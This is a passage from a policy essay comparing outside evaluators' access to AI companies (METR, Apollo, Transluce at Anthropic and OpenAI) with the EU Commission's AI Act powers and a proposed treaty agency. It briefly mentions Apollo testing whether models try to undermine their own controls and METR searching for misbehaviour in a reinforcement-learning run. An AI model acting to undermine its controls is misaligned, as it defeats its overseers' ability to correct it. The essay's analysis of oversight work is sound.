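Anthropic was the first to provide such access, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive it. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use much the same internal tools as its own risk staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into each category.

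On 5 November, METR published its first big report under this system, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

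The older arrangement looked more restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, yet Anthropic redacted nothing. They had seen only an internal version of the company's risk report, so they had less confidential information to disclose. The number of redactions is therefore a bad measure of an evaluator's freedom, because evaluators with more access have more material that might need redacting.

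In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing such an unwelcome finding is good evidence of autonomy. Technical authority is harder to establish when readers cannot see most of the evidence. The IAEA could show its Board the evidence on North Korea in closed session, but METR has no governing body of states to show its evidence to.

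OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and some of OpenAI's private safety tests. But they may not publish results on internal-only models, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI pays for the computing.

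Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer evaluation, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rule that it cannot publish what employees tell the team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

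METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run.

The critics thought this fell well short of the promise. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

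Von Arx's complaint about employees seems more serious. Investigators learn from interviews which records to ask for, and a worried engineer is unlikely to speak freely if the employer has to be told. The UN inspectors in Iraq at least had a Security Council resolution entitling them to see officials.

| Outsider | May see | May publish | May compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as the company's risk staff do | Its findings, after redactions that Anthropic decides | Nothing |
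| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from one large training run | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions | Nothing |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions and the rule on employees' statements | Nothing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and some internal safety tests | Results on released models only, subject to redactions | Nothing, but it can appeal to a board committee |
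| European Commission | Documents and models, including source code | Its decisions, while protecting trade secrets | Documents, access and changes to a model, backed by fines |

Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This resembles the IAEA's closed session, except that the committee belongs to the organisation under examination. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that the company's safety tests are poor.

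### What the European Commission can demand

All these evaluators need the developer's consent to examine a model, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, does not. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has obeyed the law, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk at EU level, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, through the developer's software interfaces or by other technical means.

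A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. The Commission can act without a request from a member state, so it is freer to initiate action against companies than the OPCW's staff are against governments. Unlike the weapons inspectorates' staff, it also makes the final decision, subject to the EU's courts.

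The Commission's power comes from the European market, which also limits it. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Apollo argued that some of the worst risks arise at this stage. Lawyers can dispute where the exemption ends, for example when a company uses an unreleased model heavily in its own work. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe and go on training it elsewhere.

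Evaluators inside the companies can see the early stages but cannot compel the companies to do anything. The Commission can compel them, but its clearest rights apply later. No outsider yet has both early access and the power to enforce it, though the MIRI draft would give both to its technical body. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish ideas by mid-December 2026 on how governments could help with such evaluations, covering who pays the evaluators and what keeps them independent.

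### The case against a strong agency

The most practical objection is that the technical body could leak secrets. Under the MIRI draft, developers must report all their training code and data for every monitored run, and the body must share information about declared runs with the United States and China. Inspectors are not allowed to remove data or storage devices, but an efficient training method may be short enough to remember. Unlike a leak from a nuclear inspectorate, which might reveal where material is stored, a leak from this body could teach a rival how to build what the treaty bans.

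Attackers already target AI evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An agency holding the secrets of every frontier developer would attract much more capable attackers, including the intelligence services of its own members.

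Mistaken accusations could also do serious harm. The draft presumes that anyone doing unauthorised AI development above the limits is trying to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of destroying humanity. The penalties begin with sanctions and could extend to disrupting a country's AI projects by other means. Inspectors in Iraq treated missing paperwork as a sign of hidden weapons, and most of those weapons did not exist. This presumption would make the same error easier to make, because the accused would have to prove that a training run was not meant to build superintelligence.

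Supporters can reply that a missed violation would be worse than a false alarm. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, that is right, and a low threshold for action makes sense. Governments that think the danger is smaller would want much stronger evidence before anyone shut down a data centre. Governments might therefore agree on every clause about chips and still disagree about how much evidence to require.

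The technical body's remit would also tend to grow. As training becomes more efficient, the body would have to lower its limits to keep them meaningful, and each reduction would apply them to more people. Scher and colleagues warn that without a ban on research, people could eventually do dangerous training on ordinary consumer computers, which they write would not be "morally desirable" to monitor. They propose restricting the research instead, which would give officials a say over what scientists may study. The nuclear inspectorate expanded its work over twenty years and still had to defend the expansion to its members. The AI body might have to make and defend a similar expansion every year or two.

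Industry could capture such a body without bribing anyone. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool off periods", evidently because assessors might otherwise move straight to a job at the company. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

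Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation also have a reason to avoid conflict with it, because they want to be invited back. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could lose half of its best access if it quarrelled with either. A treaty would remove this pressure but could replace it with pressure from governments, as the history of the OPCW shows. The agency would also still need companies to explain their systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that evaluators may have full access but their findings may still have little effect on the company's decisions.

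The MIRI draft relies mainly on vetoes to protect members from an overbearing agency, and these protect some members much more than others. If the technical body wrongly halted a training run in California, the United States could veto the decision the same day. A German company in the same position would have no government on the Council to do this for it. Article III provides no court or tribunal where the company could appeal, and the coalition has no conference in which Germany could vote.
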